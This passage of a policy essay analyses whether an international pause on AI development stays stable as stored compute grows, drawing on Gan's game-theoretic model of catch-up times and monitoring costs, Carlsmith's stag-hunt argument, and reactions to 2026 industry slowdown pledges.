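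A stockpile also makes a breakout easier to hide. AI Impacts points out that training runs above a fixed size become harder to monitor as the world's total compute grows, although monitoring may improve too. If total compute grows 16-fold, a secret project needs only a sixteenth as large a share of it to carry out the same training run.

Governments sometimes cheat without any such stockpile. Carlsmith cites the Soviet Union, which ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for many years even though it had joined the treaty banning such weapons, which had no effective means of verification.

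### The fear of moving second

The faster an intelligence explosion could run, the less time a government would have to respond after discovering a rival's secret project. Forethought argues that this makes a pause unstable. A government that suspects its rival is preparing to break the pause may decide to break it first, even if it would have preferred the pause to continue.

A country could also prepare for being caught. In the strategy Forethought describes, it would compromise the inspectors' equipment, start an intelligence explosion in secret and keep copying its new models and algorithms to a safe place. If its rivals then destroyed its data centres, it would still have a head start in the race to rebuild.

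A longer pause might raise the risk of a breakout even if the stock of chips stayed level. In a summary of Plan A titled *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that the danger of somebody secretly developing superintelligence grows with the length of the pause. Better algorithms alone could bring a secret project closer to success, and a growing supply of chips would help further.

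### A model of a two-country agreement

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates how long two rival countries would maintain a pause as compute accumulates. The leader is six months ahead of the follower. The follower makes about 81 percent of its initial progress by learning from the leader's discoveries and the rest through its own research.

If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower needs about 12 months to catch up, twice as long as its initial lag. It has less and less to learn from the leader as the gap closes. In the simplest version of the model, the catch-up time in months is

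ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

Here *G* is the gap in capability, *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning from the leader, and *a* is the speed of the follower's own research. During a pause that both countries respect, *G* stays the same. But their compute doubles every six months, so *a* would be higher for a secret project that started later. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two.

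Inspections that are fast enough at first may therefore be too slow later. Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret project. If the follower cheats on the first day, the leader can restart with two months to spare. If the follower cheats a year into the pause, it overtakes the leader before the inspectors find anything.

#### What each country stands to gain

Each government chooses whether to pause or advance. Gan assigns these values to the outcomes:

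| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 for each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 for each |

The values come from assumptions about what governments want. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control of the world is worth another 4, which they split equally unless only one advances. The risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Gan had no evidence for the values of survival and control, and describes the other national values as illustrative too.

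Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. But if inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts, and the cheater gets 1.0 from the race instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as the payoff from complying.

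The response window is the time available to catch a cheater and restart. Gan assumes that restarting takes no time, so the window for a breakout by the follower equals the catch-up time. For a breakout by the leader, Gan assumes a window of 12 months. When the window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32 percent chance, which costs more. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring.

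| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement after this cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so the agreement is worth keeping after 18 months but not after 24. It stops being worth keeping at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would refuse to pay for the inspections.

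Longer pauses would otherwise be much safer in Gan's scenario. The probability of catastrophe falls from 80 percent in a race to 27 percent with a 12-month joint pause and 7 percent with a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff period also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If it does not, a 24-month pause leaves the risk at 79 percent.

#### What changes the date

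| Change to the model | Last month in which the agreement is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

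Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout more attractive. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this research cuts the remaining risk by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the assumed 10 percent risk from a joint pause.

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement in Gan's example doesn't fail at month 31.8. From then on, the restart planned for month 36 would come before a secret project could catch up.

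When Gan varies the model's inputs one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring affect the date most. If compute did not grow, the catch-up time in the model would stay the same throughout the pause, and the agreement would have no expiry date of this kind. The model is good evidence that stored compute can undermine an agreement in principle, but it leaves out secret progress in algorithms, which could also shorten the catch-up time. Carlsmith worries that countries unable to check each other's research would expect their rivals to continue and would secretly do the same, even if they had agreed to control chips.

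The dates also depend on what counts as a successful breakout. Gan assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. But if the leader waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the start, the leader still reaches the end of the takeoff period first, in month 39.6. If success means reaching that point first, the follower gains little by cheating.

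Gan's results change considerably when the risks in the game match those in the simulation. A race then carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe, and a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring could deter it from cheating. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough that the leader's threat to join one is believable, but the agreement is worthwhile only until month 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is believable from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

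#### Why a race can still happen

Even in the months when the agreement is worth keeping, both countries might race. A country that expects the other to advance gets 1.0 by advancing too and only 0.6 by waiting, so once both expect a race, neither has a reason to stop. Monitoring makes it possible for the agreement to hold but cannot guarantee that the governments will trust each other enough to comply.

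### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's second pause would last from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as Gan's main result allows. But in Gan's model, compute grows fourfold a year, doubling every six months. At the middle of Plan A's projected range, it doubles about every 18 months from 2034. Using this slower rate in Gan's equations moves the limit from 18.9 months to somewhere between four and five and a half years, so the agreement might last almost until the planned restart. At the top of Plan A's range, the agreement would last about three to three and a half years.

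These estimates assume, as Gan does, a clear leader and follower, but Plan A would make the United States and China much more alike in both compute and algorithms. For two equal countries, Gan defines a successful breakout as one that opens a decisive lead. If opening that lead takes 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement is worthwhile until month 12.4 at Gan's rate of compute growth. At the middle rate for Plan A, Gan's formula extends this to about month 31, roughly halfway through the planned pause.

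A breakout in 2035 might also take far less than 12 months. Compute would have grown about a thousandfold since 2030, so by Forethought's formula an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about three days. If speed grew only with the square root of compute, it would take about 12 days. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring is inversely proportional to the response window, and the countries can afford it only if the window is at least 6.89 months. With a window of three to 12 days, monitoring would have to be roughly 20 to 70 times cheaper.

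The continuous public records that Kokotajlo proposes might make monitoring that cheap. But governments would also have to respond within days, by restarting their own research or destroying the cheater's data centres. So the slower growth of compute after 2034 is only somewhat reassuring, because the countries would already have an enormous stockpile when the second pause began.

### When each side prefers restraint

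Carlsmith argues that countries developing AI may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the risk of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, your country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and a stronger position in the world may not be worth that.

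This is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers to help with the stag if the others will, so nobody needs to be forced. But cooperation can fail if some hunters expect the others to leave.

If a breakout by one country is dangerous enough, Gan's payoffs become a stag hunt, in which neither country would want to cheat on a partner it trusted, even with no inspectors. Gan assumes a lone breakout carries a 20 percent risk. If that risk were above 34 percent and the other values stayed the same, cheating on a cooperative rival would be worth less than the 2.5 each country gets when both cooperate.

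Trust would still matter a great deal. If the risk is 40 percent whether one country advances or both do, pausing without monitoring is the better choice only while a government thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below one in three. That threshold would fall to about 23 percent if stored compute made the rival's head start so decisive that the waiting country got nothing. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Wagman wants shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that would work without trust.

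A stockpile could therefore make governments more or less likely to break the pause. It makes a rival's breakout more frightening, which is a reason to go first. But it may also make a country's own breakout more likely to end in catastrophe, which would deter only leaders who believe they could lose control of their own AI.

Carlsmith acknowledges that some leaders may not believe this and might rush whatever their rivals did. He also warns that pessimism about cooperation can be self-fulfilling. If each government announces that the other is bound to cheat, both have more reason to prepare for a race.

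### The slowdown pledges of September 2026

The response to Amodei's call for slower development shows some of the pressure a formal pause would face. Elon Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would take similar steps, according to Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The newspaper, which the Chinese state owns, argued that the companies really wanted to protect their market dominance, and pointed out that they were still adding computing power, developing new models and preparing to sell shares to the public.

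*Global Times* has an interest in questioning American motives, but its point about computing power matters even if the executives were sincere. A voluntary pledge lasts only as long as each company wants to keep it. If one company resumed at full speed, the others would have the hardware to follow almost immediately.

Several policy experts doubted that pledges would be enough. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin argued that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. In the council's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, his colleague Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, called the commitments a start but wanted enforceable standards and independent oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (October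 2026) similarly concluded that a new AI accord would need binding enforcement or federal oversight. The pledges were made before any long pause had created a stockpile of compute, so these judgments are evidence of the competitive pressure that a stockpile would add to.

American officials also framed the question as a contest with China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the United States could not have a moratorium without losing its edge over China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important. Chinese experts quoted in the same article thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China.

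Carlsmith worries about such statements because they encourage each country to expect a race. The Atlantic Council was more guarded in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title continues "Don't count them out either." It appeared before the two countries' leaders met, with catastrophic risks from AI at the top of their agenda. Even if the leaders agreed to a pause, a government determined to stay ahead would find it hard to leave a large stockpile of compute unused once it suspected its rival of cheating.
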